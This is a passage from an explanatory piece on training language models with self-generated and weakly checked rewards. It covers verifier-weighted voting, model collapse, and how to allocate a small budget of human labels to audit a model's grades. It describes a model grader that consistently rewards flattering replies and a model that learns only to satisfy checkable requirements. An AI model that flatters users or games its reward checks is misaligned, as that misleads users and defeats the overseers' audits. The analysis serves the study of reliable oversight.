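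The weight $\omega$ was 5 in the best setting. In the coat example, the wrong answer, 200, beats the right answer, 192, by 7 to 5 in an ordinary vote. If three of the right responses pass the check and no wrong ones do, 192 wins by 17 to 7. But wrong responses can also pass, because a program can correctly carry out a mistaken plan. If three of them also pass because their programs add back 20% of the original price, 200 wins by 19 to 17.

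Checked voting did better than plain voting in all 15 comparisons on mathematics tests. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%, although this amounts to one and a half problems out of 30. Accuracy was 18.3% when the second model, which checks the responses, could read them but couldn't run code, so about half of the gain came from reading alone. With 16 responses per question, checked voting reached 20.0% and used 60% fewer tokens than plain voting with 64.

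The checker was right about only 73% to 75% of the responses. Giving extra weight to responses that passed worked better than discarding all those that failed, and a very weak checker could make the labels less stable than they were under plain voting. The gain over plain voting was much larger on the puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, where a logic solver tested each solution. Plain voting had made the model worse at those puzzles, but checked voting raised its accuracy from 52.1% to 78.5%.

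Preliminary evidence from He et al. suggests that models can keep improving without collapse when the reward comes from a task whose answers are much easier to check than to find. Such a reward doesn't guarantee this, since Lin's programming model collapsed even though a grading program supplied its reward.

### What a machine can check in a conversation

Few conversations offer an outside check like this. Only about one in eight of the sampled WildChat requests involved coding or mathematics, and some of those, such as requests to explain a piece of code, must have lacked a test.

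A program can still check parts of an ordinary reply. It can count the words in a wedding toast, confirm that the toast mentions both spouses' names, or look for a quotation in the document it supposedly came from. These checks catch mistakes, but a dull toast can pass them all. A model trained on these checks alone would learn only to meet the stated requirements.

For everything else, the trainer needs labels from people. Luo and colleagues ran the closest test of what a few such labels can do, using MemReward on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' replies. Accuracy at predicting those preferences was 57.3% with a fifth of the labels alone, 59.0% when MemReward predicted rewards for the rest, and 63.0% with every label. MemReward closed less than a third of the gap, and the task was choosing between two replies, which is simpler than writing a good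 one.

### Spending 500 labels on 100,000 conversations

Suppose a model has graded the last reply in each of 100,000 conversations as good or bad, and 8,000 of the grades are wrong. The trainer doesn't know how many are wrong, but can pay people to check 500 of them.

The model graded each reply several times, and in 10,000 conversations its grades differed. These conversations contain 3,000 of the errors. The other 5,000 errors are among the 90,000 conversations where the model always gave the same grade. Of those 5,000 errors, 1,800 occurred because the model gave good grades to flattering replies when users asked for an opinion on their own short stories.

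| Where the 500 labels go | Errors found, on average | Estimate of the overall error rate | Flattery errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random conversations | 40 | 8%, give or take 2.4 points | 9 |
| Disputed conversations only | 150 | None | 0 |
| 250 disputed, 250 undisputed | 89 | 8%, give or take 2.6 points | 5 |

Targeted labelling finds almost four times as many errors as a random audit, but the 30% error rate it finds applies only to disputed grades. A trainer who applied that rate to the whole log would expect 30,000 errors instead of 8,000. Targeted labelling also misses the flattery completely, because the model was consistent about it.

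The trainer can split the labels between the two groups, pick conversations at random within each, and weight the two error rates by group size. This estimates the overall error rate almost as precisely as a fully random audit does, and it finds more than twice as many errors.

Correcting 150 grades, or even 500, hardly changes a set with 8,000 errors. The labels are more useful if they reveal a pattern. After reading five flattering replies about short stories, a trainer could search the log for similar requests, check 50 more, and remove the whole group. This would eliminate 1,800 errors that all push the model in the same direction, whereas scattered errors partly cancel in a large batch. Rarer patterns are easier to miss: if a shared error affects only 200 conversations, a random audit of 500 has a 37% chance of finding no examples.

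The reviewers also make mistakes. If they misjudge 5% of the correct grades and 5% of the wrong ones, a true error rate of 8% will look like about 12%. If they also favor flattering replies, they will approve the same replies as the model, and the audit won't reveal the problem however many labels the trainer buys.

Repeated training needs new grades after each round, because the model writes new replies and a person's grade applies only to the reply that person read. The answer to a mathematics question, by contrast, can be reused in every round. If 500 labels are spread over five rounds, each round gets 100, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points on the error rate. That is enough to detect a collapse, but probably not a rise in the error rate from 8% to 10%.
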